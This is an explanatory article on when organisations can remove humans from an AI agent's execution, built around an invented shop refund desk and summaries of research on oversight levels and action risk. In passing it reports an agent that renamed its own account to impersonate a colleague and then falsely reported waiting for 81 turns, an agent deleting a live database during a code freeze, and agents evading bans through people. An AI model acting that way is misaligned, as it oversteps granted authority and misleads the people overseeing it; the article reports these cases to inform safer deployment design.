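# When an AI agent may act without a human: the criteria for taking people out of execution

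## What it means to take a human out of execution

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code shell or a payment system. A chatbot can draft a reply to an unhappy customer for staff to send, while an agent can send the reply, refund the money and close the case itself. Organisations that deploy agents must therefore decide, for each kind of action, whether a person should approve it first, watch it happen or stay out of it.

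Execution means carrying out a task, including approving individual actions. It does not include setting the goal, auditing the work afterwards or having the power to stop it, so a company can take people out of execution and still keep them in all of those roles.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition. It quotes OpenAI, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The mechanism is less disputed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which engineers call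 the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop waits for a person. Whether a human has to approve a step therefore depends largely on how developers built the harness.

### One refund, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop's agent decides 10,000 refund requests a month, and a clerk approves each decision before it takes effect. The approvals cost $1.50 each, or $15,000 a month. A wrong decision costs the shop $40 on each of the 9,800 ordinary requests and $800 on each of the 200 large ones. If every decision were wrong, the shop would lose $552,000. Large refunds would account for $160,000 of that, or 29%, although they make up only 2% of the requests.

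The head of customer service writes a refund policy and gives an agent access to the order records and the payment system. A customer then writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, finds the order, compares the delivery date with the policy and proposes a refund. A clerk looks at the proposal and clicks "approve". The agent sends the payment, checks that it went through, writes to the customer and closes the case. A supervisor has a screen that shows the number and value of refunds each hour. The operations director can switch the agent off and has to explain any losses to the owners.

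*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides agent runs into similar phases, from scoping and authorisation through planning, execution, checking and recovery to audit. Sorting the work by person is more useful for deciding who can leave. The head of customer service sets the goal, with its permissions and limits. The clerk gives approval, the only part of execution still done by a human here. The supervisor monitors the agent, and the director halts it if necessary and answers for the result.

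If the shop removes the clerk's checkpoint, a proposed refund goes straight to payment. The policy still applies, the director still has the switch, and the owners still know whom to ask about losses. So the first and last roles can remain when the second is removed, but they become harder to perform well because the clerk was supplying common sense that nobody had written down.

Wang and colleagues retell a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The task gave it no authority to edit user accounts, but its login allowed it to. A person approving each action would probably have stopped the renaming.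 Without that person, whoever sets the agent's permissions has to prevent such actions.

The director's power to halt the agent depends on some form of monitoring, by a person or by software. Without it, the director might learn about a bad week of refunds only from the quarterly accounts, too late for an off-switch to help much.

### In, on and out of the loop

These arrangements are usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part while the action happens.

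A human is "in" the loop if the system waits for their approval, and "on" the loop if it goes ahead unless they stop it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call the first a gate and the second a switch. They point to a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind between these levels, though the scale presents the change as one more increment. If the clerk at the refund desk is off sick, for example, a level 5 system leaves every refund unpaid, while a level 6 system pays them all.

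It also matters when the human can intervene. If refunds wait overnight and go out in the morning unless the clerk objects, the clerk is on the loop even without watching in real time, because they can still stop each refund. An auditor who reads closed cases on Friday can only change how the agent handles later ones. Baum and Laux also count this auditor as on the loop, along with a person who sets limits in advance and revises them. Their example of the latter is a car that brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, but whose braking sensitivity a person can adjust. Under the plainer definition above, both the auditor and the person who sets limits are out of the loop. Anyone told that a system has "a human on the loop" should ask whether that human can stop a single action or only change the rules for later ones.

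The labels vary across other papers too. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) reserves "in the loop" for agents that pass a case to a person when their confidence is low, and calls mandatory approval "human-in-command". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) stays close to the common usage. In its count of published coding-agent loops, 36% include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive or financial, or that reach live systems or the outside world.

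None of these labels measures how good the human's contribution is. A clerk who approves everything without reading it is in the loop, but according to Baum and Laux, that does not make the clerk an overseer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where wrong decisions can do significant harm. It also describes such involvement as often impractical, partly because some decisions happen too fast and partly because people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias).

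### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role in each. To show that the levels differ only in design, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and ask the agent each time for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The right-hand column below applies their roles to the invented shop.

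| User's role | In the research task | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | The clerk handles the case and asks the agent to find the order |
| Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and work in parallel; the user can take over at any time | Clerk and agent divide the cases, and the clerk can take any of them back |
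| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for feedback and preferences | The agent handles the case and asks the clerk how to treat a gift without a receipt |
| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for blockers, credentials and consequential actions | The clerk signs off payments |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | Nobody sits at the desk; the director has the logs and the switch |

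The bottom row shows the refund desk with its human out of execution. Someone still made the request and someone can still end it, but no one can correct an individual refund before it goes out. The row above, "Approver", covers both a clerk who signs off all 10,000 refunds and one who sees only the 200 large ones, so the level alone is not enough to determine how much of the execution a human still controls.

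Feng and colleagues argue more broadly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. The shop therefore can't decide whether to take the clerk out of execution based on a better model or a higher benchmark score alone.

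Autonomy is not fully separate from capability, though, as Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy shows. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and assigns the autonomy level at which it did so. This procedure measures what the agent can manage, which is close to capability. The two ideas fit together if capability sets a ceiling and the developer chooses a level at or below it. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate, which fits this reading. However, they acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's intervention may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided.

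### What deployed agents were allowed to do in 2025

The most detailed account of practice is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those practitioners, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and 60 of the 86 answered a question about how many steps the agent ran before a human intervened. In 68% of their systems it ran at most ten steps (the paper's main text has "fewer than 10"), and in 47% fewer than five.

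The other headline figure, that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, comes from only 31 respondents. They could choose several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge, so the answers can't establish that they relied primarily on human evaluation. Evaluation here includes expert checks during development as well as checks on live output, so the 74% is not the share of agents whose actions a human must approve.

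In the interviews, reliability was the main difficulty, and teams dealt with it by restricting what the agent could do. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows that people had laid out in advance. One team's agent investigated software incidents and wrote reports but could change nothing in the live system. In another, engineers carried out the agent's recommendations themselves. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians gave its agent more freedom. A model scored the confidence of each response, and experts received the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the rest. Most of the confident responses presumably went through without expert review, which nearly takes the human out of execution for that part of the work.

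Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. Newer models have also long since overtaken those the teams were using, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the step counts may well be higher today. The teams' reasons for limiting their agents will probably remain relevant longer than these figures. The teams deliberately gave up some capability for control, the kind of design decision that Feng and colleagues describe. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may endure as a design principle, and *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that systems of humans and agents together should come before autonomy.

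### Three conditions for removing the clerk

The case for taking a person out of execution rests on three conditions.

- **Predictable outcomes:** tests and past cases put bounds on what the agent will do in use, how often it will go wrong and how badly.
- **Reliable monitoring:** a person, program or model catches enough of the agent's errors, early enough to stop them or undo them.
- **Little added by the human:** the losses a reviewer prevents barely exceed, or fall short of, the cost of the review and the harm of the reviewer's own mistakes.

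These conditions recur separately across the literature, but no single standard appears to set all three. Wulf and colleagues come closest. They studied customer and technical service software and concluded that an agent can work with no human involvement where the domain is predictable, the system is highly reliable, and any error is minor and easy to reverse. One of their examples is Microsoft software that detects unusual vibration in a machine, books a technician and orders the parts. Their evidence is public material, much of it from the vendors, and they don't explain how they derived their reliability threshold of accuracy above 95%. At the refund desk, 95% accuracy would mean 500 wrong decisions a month. The shop would lose $20,000 if all 500 were ordinary refunds, and $172,000 if they included all 200 large ones.

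On predictability, *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) calls for evidence before an agent advances to each new stage of autonomy, and keeps human oversight at the policy level even at the last stage. On monitoring, Feng and colleagues note that users of a fully autonomous agent need good tools to know when to use the off-switch.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the third condition. It models a person who receives advice from an AI but overlooks how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. Once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than the person does with its help. When the overlap is moderate, an AI that only matches the human has not reached that level, because the assisted human still does better than either alone. When the overlap is severe, the AI should decide alone as soon as it surpasses the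 human. If the person weighed the advice perfectly, removing them would never improve decisions in the model. The relevant comparison for the shop is therefore between the agent alone and the agent with the clerk as the clerk actually behaves, including any mistakes.

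## Settling how people and the agent work together first

To compare the agent alone with the agent and the clerk together, the shop has to know what the clerk does. The job description lists only approving refunds. A supervisor who sat at the desk for a week would also see the clerk hold back several claims because different customers had sent the same photograph of a broken kettle, a trick the refund policy doesn't mention. The supervisor would see the clerk explain refusals to customers, some of whom then find the missing receipt. If the shop relied on the job description and removed the clerk, it would lose both services without having decided to.

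Some researchers therefore want organisations to settle the working arrangement between people and agents first, and to let the agent's autonomy follow from it.

### Why collaboration might come before autonomy

The position paper *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* criticises an "autonomy-first" mindset, in which researchers count every reduction in human involvement as progress. It proposes judging AI systems by how well they work with people. Its reasons are unreliable output, underspecified goals and unclear accountability.

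Language models sometimes make things up, so an agent may act on a plausible but false claim. A person who follows the work can correct the claim before the agent acts on it. How much this matters depends on the model and the task. The paper gives no error rates, so an organisation has to measure them for its own agent.

People also give incomplete instructions. The shop's policy promises a refund for goods that "arrive damaged", but a customer may have dropped the kettle while unpacking it. Unless the agent can ask a human colleague, it has to choose how to interpret the policy. Better models will probably guess right more often, but they can't look up a decision that the shop's owners haven't made yet, so this argument is likely to hold for longer than the one about false claims.

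The paper points out that existing law does not hold an agent responsible for harm, and that it can be hard to say whether the developer or the deployer is accountable. A human operator or supervisor could take that responsibility, but they can do so without taking part in execution, like the shop's operations director. A clerk who signs off every refund may just get blamed for errors they had no time to find.

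The paper uses a simple utility formula to define the best amount of human involvement, and predicts that this amount will fall as AI improves. It therefore argues about the order in which things should happen, whereas others argue that nobody should ever build fully autonomous agents. The paper also acknowledges that human feedback can be slow, expensive and wrong, so it recommends that agents handle many subtasks alone and involve people at critical decision points. Finding those points takes a more detailed method.

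### Interdependence analysis

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, reached a similar position more than a decade earlier. In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to stop organising its work around levels of autonomy. Those levels focused attention on the machine, but designers needed to decide how people and computers should share the thinking and how that split should change during a mission.

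*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a method for making such decisions that they developed in their work on human-robot teams. In an interdependence analysis, designers break a job into steps and list the abilities each step needs. They then ask who could do the step and how reliably, who else could help, and whether that help would save time, prevent errors or be indispensable. Finally, they work out what each party has to see, predict and influence in the other's work.

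The last part turns the analysis into a list of things to build. Suppose a walking robot can choose its own footholds but sometimes chooses badly on rubble, and an operator could help. The operator needs to see the ground the robot is considering, know which foothold it is about to use, and be able to change it. Assigning the choice of footholds to whichever party does it better would leave out these requirements.

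Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, apply related ideas to software teams. In their model, an agent's authority depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same agent might have broad authority in a prototype and very little in a regulated product. They distinguish between the authority to carry out a task, to break it into subtasks, to start new tasks unprompted, and to change the collaboration itself, for example by changing who takes part. They illustrate the model with an existing tool in which several agents write and rank software requirements, but they don't test whether teams that use the model do better.

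### Mapping the refund desk

These ideas combine into a procedure that a small organisation could finish in a few days:

1. List the steps of the work as people actually do it, including steps that no document mentions.
2. For each step, write down who can do it, who can help and what each of them must see.
3. Record what the human contributes. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, offer a useful sorting into capabilities, information and authority.
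4. Name every handover: what triggers it, who receives the case, what information goes with it, and what happens if nobody responds.
5. State what the agent may decide alone and what it must pass to a person.

Applied to the refund desk, the first three steps might produce the following map.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | What they must see | What the clerk contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
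| Read the request and find the order | Agent | Clerk, if the order number is missing | Message and order records | Very little |
| Compare the case with the policy | Agent | Clerk, if the policy doesn't cover the case | Policy, photographs, delivery date | Capability: judging unwritten exceptions |
| Approve the refund | Agent or clerk | Supervisor, for large amounts | Proposed amount and reasons | Authority, and a second look |
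| Notice a new kind of fraud | Clerk | Agent, by grouping similar claims | Many claims side by side, including paid ones | Capability: seeing that something is odd |
| Pay and close the case | Agent | Nobody | Confirmation of payment | Nothing |
| Explain a refusal | Clerk or agent | Agent, by drafting the letter | Reason for refusal and earlier messages | Information from the customer, and authority to reopen the case |

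"Removing the clerk" involves several decisions. The approval step usually prompts the discussion, but it may be the easiest of the clerk's contributions to replace.

Fraud is harder, because the clerk recognises the repeated photograph by seeing all the claims. If the agent forwards only the cases it finds doubtful, the clerk will stop noticing new tricks, because they look like ordinary claims to the agent. The clerk will still be responsible for catching fraud but will no longer see the claims needed to do it. The shop could ask someone to compare a batch of paid claims every week, but this would find fraud only after the money had gone.

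When a customer disputes a refusal, the case goes to the clerk with the original request, the relevant part of the policy and the agent's reason, so that the clerk can explain the decision. If the clerk doesn't reply within a day, the case goes to the supervisor. The clerk also needs the authority to overturn the decision, because otherwise they can only repeat the agent's letter to the customer.

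Hasan and colleagues' four kinds of authority make a good checklist for the last step of the procedure. The shop's agent may process a request and split the work into steps. It may not offer refunds nobody has asked for or change which cases reach the clerk. The shop could easily forget that last limit, but without it, an agent told to shorten the queue might start closing disputes itself, reducing how much of its work a person sees.

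Michael Schrage of MIT proposes putting such limits in an "Agent Charter". As the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes it, the charter states which human interests the agent represents, what it may decide independently and what it must escalate. In Schrage's example, a finance chief preparing for an earnings call, exhausted at midnight, may want an agent to clear seventeen open decisions but, once rested, would want to challenge the assumptions behind them. The charter is a theoretical proposal, but the shop faces the question of interests in practice. The head of customer service may want a short queue while the owners want few wrong payments, and the agent needs instructions on which comes first.

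### What people add when they share a task with an agent

Mapping the work shows where people could help, and experiments give some idea of whether they do. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a workspace in which a person and an agent can both edit the work and send messages at any time. Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could ask questions or wait for an answer. Users then judged the result against what a fully autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

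The joint result won in 86% of the travel sessions (95% confidence interval 76% to 96%), 74% of the data analyses (62% to 86%) and 66% of the related-work sections (53% to 79%). The advantage in the writing task could therefore be quite small.

These results fit the argument about underspecified goals. Travellers rarely put every preference into the first message. The collaborative agent could ask about the rest, while the autonomous agent had only that message to work from. A better-written request might have narrowed the gap. People may also favour a plan they have spent time shaping.

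Shao and colleagues ran a second set of trials in which a language model played the user and each team had at most 30 steps. Collaboration had a visible drawback in these trials. For trip planning, the table compares autonomous agents with collaborative agents that first decided whether to act, send a message or wait.

| Model and arrangement | Plans delivered | Average score of delivered plans (0 to 1) | Average if missing plans score zero |
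|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, autonomous | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, collaborative | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, autonomous | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaborative | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. It reverses the ranking for GPT-4o, whose delivered plans were better but whose teams ran out of steps more often. A simpler collaborative agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not decide separately when to speak, delivered only 68% of its plans. With real people, the delivery rate was 100% because the participants pushed the work to completion.

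Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people. Some agents, for example, gave no progress updates or ignored what the person had written. Much newer models have replaced those in the study, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The result on turn-taking is likely to stay relevant longer. When the researchers compared the same agent with and without forced turns between it and the human, 70% of participants in each of two tasks preferred the version without them. Each task had only 20 comparisons, but the results suggest that the design of the handovers matters even when the model stays the same.

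People usually coordinate the work and call on AI when they want it. Tang and colleagues describe a Human Tool arrangement in which the agent coordinates, and calls on the person when it needs a skill, information or permission. They cite a meta-analysis in which collaboration tended to help when humans outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. They think it hurts because people continue to coordinate and check work that the AI could organise better.

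Tang and colleagues tested the arrangement on 32 people, half of whom planned trips while the others outlined stories. Each person worked for 15 minutes with the agent in charge and 15 minutes in charge themselves, in varying order. Both versions used GPT-4o. They report better performance with the agent in charge, and less perceived effort in the kind of task where AI has the advantage. The sample was small and young, and the tasks were short. The study also didn't include an agent working entirely alone, so it can't show whether the person was needed.

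At the refund desk, an agent in charge would handle routine refunds alone and ask the clerk about cases such as a gift without a receipt. The clerk would no longer need to approve most refunds. This arrangement would not replace the clerk's ability to spot fraud, because the agent can ask for help only when it notices that it needs help.

### Checking only at the end of a chain

Once the map is complete, the shop can decide how many checkpoints it needs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers an economic model for this decision that treats work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or the AI can do it and a person checks the result. If the check fails, the AI tries again, so the expected human time for a step the AI does is the time for one check divided by the AI's chance of success.

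Several AI steps in a row can form a chain, in which a person checks only the last output. The expected human time for a chain is

time to check the last step ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × … × success rate of the last step).

A longer chain fails more often, but it needs only one check per attempt. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, in arbitrary units of time:

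| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the faster option for each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and the AI does the third, for a total time of 35.4. If the AI does all three and a person checks only at the end, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The AI does the second step even though a person could do it in about half the time, because handing it to a person would interrupt the chain.

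The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a workflow has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. When the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units. When the two suitable steps are next to each other, they can share a check, and the total falls to about 24. A firm may therefore gain more from rearranging its workflow than from automating one more step.

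In the three-step example, the whole chain succeeds in only about 26% of attempts, so the person has to reject almost three results for every one they accept. The saving holds only if the person recognises every bad result at the end and a failed attempt does no harm, both of which the model assumes. The basic version also assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step, although Demirer and colleagues note that chaining can still be worthwhile if each extra step adds a little checking time.

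These assumptions may not hold for refunds. A clerk who reads a polite, well-organised refund proposal may not notice that the agent looked up the wrong order two steps earlier. If the chain includes the payment, a failed attempt has already sent the money. The shop could let the agent read the request, find the order, compare it with the policy and draft the proposal without stopping, then have a clerk check it just before payment. The proposal would have to show the order and the policy clause it relies on, so that the clerk could spot an earlier mistake.

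Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. One dataset covers about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 US occupations, and a language model put the tasks into a likely order. The other contains 13,482 business process steps in the order practitioners recorded. In both, the steps that AI carried out were next to each other far more often than by chance. Among similar steps, AI was also more likely to carry out those whose neighbours it carried out too. Workflows used less AI when the steps suited to it were scattered.

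This supports the claim about clustering but provides little evidence about checking only at the end, because the researchers had to merge the usage records for automated and human-assisted work into one category. The data also don't show how many errors the final checks caught. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary, Horton and Shahidi found that human input at the start and end of a group of tasks maximises efficiency. The Initiative also reports work by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. For a shop that could lose $800 on a large refund, an extra stop in the middle may be worth the time it takes.

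### How software developers divide the work

Software developers have more experience with agents than people in most other professions, and their habits show which work people keep for themselves when they are free to choose. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied the writings of four prominent early adopters from 2025. They then surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly.

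Among these users, 86% said the final decision on whether a change is ready to ship should rest entirely or mainly with a human, and 83% said the same about deciding what a task must achieve. However, 84% gave throwaway prototypes mainly or entirely to the agent, and 66% did the same with writing code and checking it with automated tests. Developers therefore already leave much of the execution to agents, but still set the goal and accept the result themselves. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for their agents' mistakes.

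The early adopters of 2025 decided for themselves which information mattered for a task and how to split the work into reviewable pieces, while the users of 2026 shared both jobs about equally with the agent. Ververs and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep redefining their roles. The sample came from personal networks and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The percentages also reflect what developers think should happen, which may differ from what they do when they are busy.

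The survey also asked developers when they would rather hand a task to the agent and inspect the result, and when they would rather work on it together. For a familiar task with an easily checked result, 34% of users leaned towards working together, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. In their written answers, users said they hand over work when the requirements are clear and the result is easy to verify, and stay involved when they need to understand the code or don't trust the agent.

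### A contest that barred human help

The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, seems to contradict the case for collaboration. The competing AI systems had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without any human help. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

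This is strong evidence against any rule that a person must take part in every step of difficult technical work. Requiring human approval would have slowed the systems down, and Ghanem argues that a framework that can't accommodate the result is useless in practice.

But before the contest began, people had chosen the software, defined the task, planted the flaws and decided what would count as an acceptable patch. Because the organisers knew about all 63 planted flaws, they knew that the systems had missed nine. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed besides the 18 they found. A company that ran the same systems on its own software wouldn't know how many flaws they had missed either, and a bad patch might interrupt its service, not just lose points.

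Ghanem leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the software is supposed to do, answering for the outcome and stopping the system as a last resort. None of these is part of execution, so Ghanem's position is compatible with settling the division of work first, as long as that division is allowed to leave people out of execution altogether. The position is much harder to reconcile with the idea that progress in AI consists of closer collaboration.

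People can choose collaboration out of habit, just as they can choose autonomy. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* would measure progress by how well AI works with people, but a customer with a broken kettle mainly wants the right refund, quickly. If the shop rated its agent on how well it worked with the clerk, the agent might keep the clerk busy with questions whose answers change nothing. The third of agent users who would collaborate even on a familiar, easily checked task may be wasting time in the same way, though some may have good reasons, such as wanting to keep up their skills.

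The opposite preference can be just as unexamined. One respondent told Ververs and colleagues that "the dream is 0% collab 100% divide", and another, after almost 30 years of coding, never wanted to write a line again. Only 14 of the 154 written answers in their study expressed purely personal preferences like these, for or against working with agents. Such wishes about one's own working day are legitimate, but an employer can't use them to judge whether the agent's work needs a check.

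The map of the refund desk helps guard against both habits, because it has to state what the person contributes at each human step. If nobody can name a case in which the clerk changed the outcome of a step, that step is a candidate for the agent alone. But the map can be wrong, since people often can't describe the things they do well. A clerk may be right to question a claim but only be able to say that it "looked funny". Asking the clerk to go through last month's odd cases one by one will probably reveal more than asking for a general description of the job.

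## Choosing which actions can be considered at all

The map of the refund desk has one row for approving a refund, which covers both a $40 payment to the card a customer used and an $800 payment to a bank account the customer supplied yesterday. If the shop asks whether "the agent" can pay without a clerk, it gets one answer for both. It should instead ask about each action class, meaning a group of actions similar enough in stakes and reversibility to share one rule on human involvement.

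In Ghanem's example from software security, an agent that tests a company's defences can attack either an isolated copy of a system or the live system customers use. He would let the agent attack the copy within limits set in advance but require a person to approve each live target, so he considers "should the tester be autonomous?" the wrong question.

Some organisations classify whole agents rather than individual actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the drug company MSD uses five levels of agency to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs before launch. This helps reviewers focus on the agents that need it most, but someone still has to decide which of each agent's actions need approval.

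A class can also be too broad. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them. A developer can permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads documentation. A later command might begin the same way and then write an unexpected file, so CodeBuddy can ask again when a command looks riskier than the approved pattern. Similarly, the shop's class "refunds up to $40" would be too broad if a customer could split an $800 claim into twenty parts. IMDA suggests refusing by default any action that fits no class.

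### Five properties of an action

Ghanem sorts actions by consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure.

Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong. One wrong $40 refund does little harm, but an agent can repeat the mistake across all refunds of the same kind. If every ordinary refund in a month were wrong, the shop would lose $392,000, more than twice the $160,000 at stake in large refunds. The shop therefore needs to consider how many errors could pile up before anyone noticed, as well as the cost of one.

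Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Ghanem treats it as the most important of the five because it limits the harm from an error to the expense of fixing it. He cites a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database during a declared code freeze. The freeze did not stop the agent, but the data could be recovered from a snapshot. Reversibility also depends on how other people respond to the action. IMDA contrasts an agent booking a meeting, which is easy to move, with one emailing people outside the organisation. A change that triggers a contract or a sale is hard to undo even if the database entry is easy to correct.

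Time-criticality is the time available for a decision compared with the time a competent person needs to review it. When a computer is sending company data to an attacker, waiting for approval may defeat the purpose of disconnecting it. The company then has to either let the agent act within limits or not automate the action. Customers like fast refunds, but most refunds can wait until morning, so urgency is rarely a reason for a shop to drop the clerk's approval.

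An action is verifiable if a check independent of the agent can establish that it is right. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks five kinds of check: a deterministic test, a fixed rule, a delayed result from the real world, a model's judgement and a human checkpoint. It warns against treating a model's opinion as a deterministic test. Software at the refund desk can confirm that an order exists, that the proposed amount doesn't exceed the price and that the shop hasn't already refunded it, but no deterministic test can establish that the kettle in a photograph cracked in transit. A second model could give an opinion, but the photograph might mislead it as well as the agent.

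Adversarial exposure is whether an opponent can shape what the agent sees, or whether the action affects the safeguards themselves, such as alarm thresholds. Customers write the refund requests and take the photographs, so exposure is high. A fraudster who finds a photograph that works will use it again and may tell others, so an error rate measured on honest claims is a poor guide to how often the agent will be fooled.

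Ghanem combines the criteria into a rule for the highest level of autonomy an action may have. The table puts it in simpler terms.

| Highest level | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Undo is automatic and fast, consequence is low, an independent check is strong and exposure is low | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| Human on the loop | The action is easy to undo or verify and too urgent for review, or it misses only one condition for the row above | Blocking a suspicious network address for a limited time |
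| Human in the loop | Consequence is high or undoing is hard, and there is time for an informed review | Adding generated code that controls logins |
| Advice only | Checks are weak, and consequence or exposure is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| Always a human decision | The action changes the requirements, the agent's limits or the model, or disables a control | Widening the range of actions an agent may take alone |

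The rows overlap. For example, a harmless email might meet every condition for full autonomy except that nobody can unsend it. Missing one condition puts a human on the loop, but being hard to undo puts a human in the loop. Read literally, the second row also allows a grave and irreversible action if it is urgent and easy to verify, although Ghanem writes elsewhere that actions an agent takes within preset limits should be reversible. When two rows apply, the stricter one is the safer starting point.

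Ghanem leaves the meaning of "high" and "low" to whoever is accountable for the outcome, so two companies could both follow the rule and still treat the same action differently. He presents the framework as a design argument and reports no experiment on whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents. The framework's main practical use is to make people state why they consider an action safe enough to delegate.

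### From OpenAI's questions to Singapore's tiers

Reversibility was already central to OpenAI's 2023 guidance, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. In one hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

They recommend that the user approve actions such as large irreversible payments, even if the chance of error is small. They suggest barring agents from some actions altogether, such as controlling weapons. Actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. They also point out that an agent could evade a ban by persuading someone by email to do the forbidden thing. A company that blocks its agent from making payments should therefore also consider whether the agent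 can write to the finance department.

Much of the 2023 paper is open questions, including whether contracts should always need a user's approval and how to stop approvals from becoming a "rubber stamp". IMDA's framework, which it revised in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, gives organisations more guidance on what to choose. It recommends considering human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour, and letting users add their own limits. IMDA's example of atypical behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. By the same logic, a $40 refund that would normally be routine might need human approval if it is the customer's fourth in a month.

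IMDA also separates the severity of a possible failure from its likelihood, which rises with the complexity of the task and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. Ghanem's five criteria mostly concern severity and the chance of catching or undoing an error. An action can meet all five and still be a poor candidate for execution without a human because the agent gets it wrong too often.

The most concrete case in the framework comes from Dayos, a software company that gave an agent its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

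- The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

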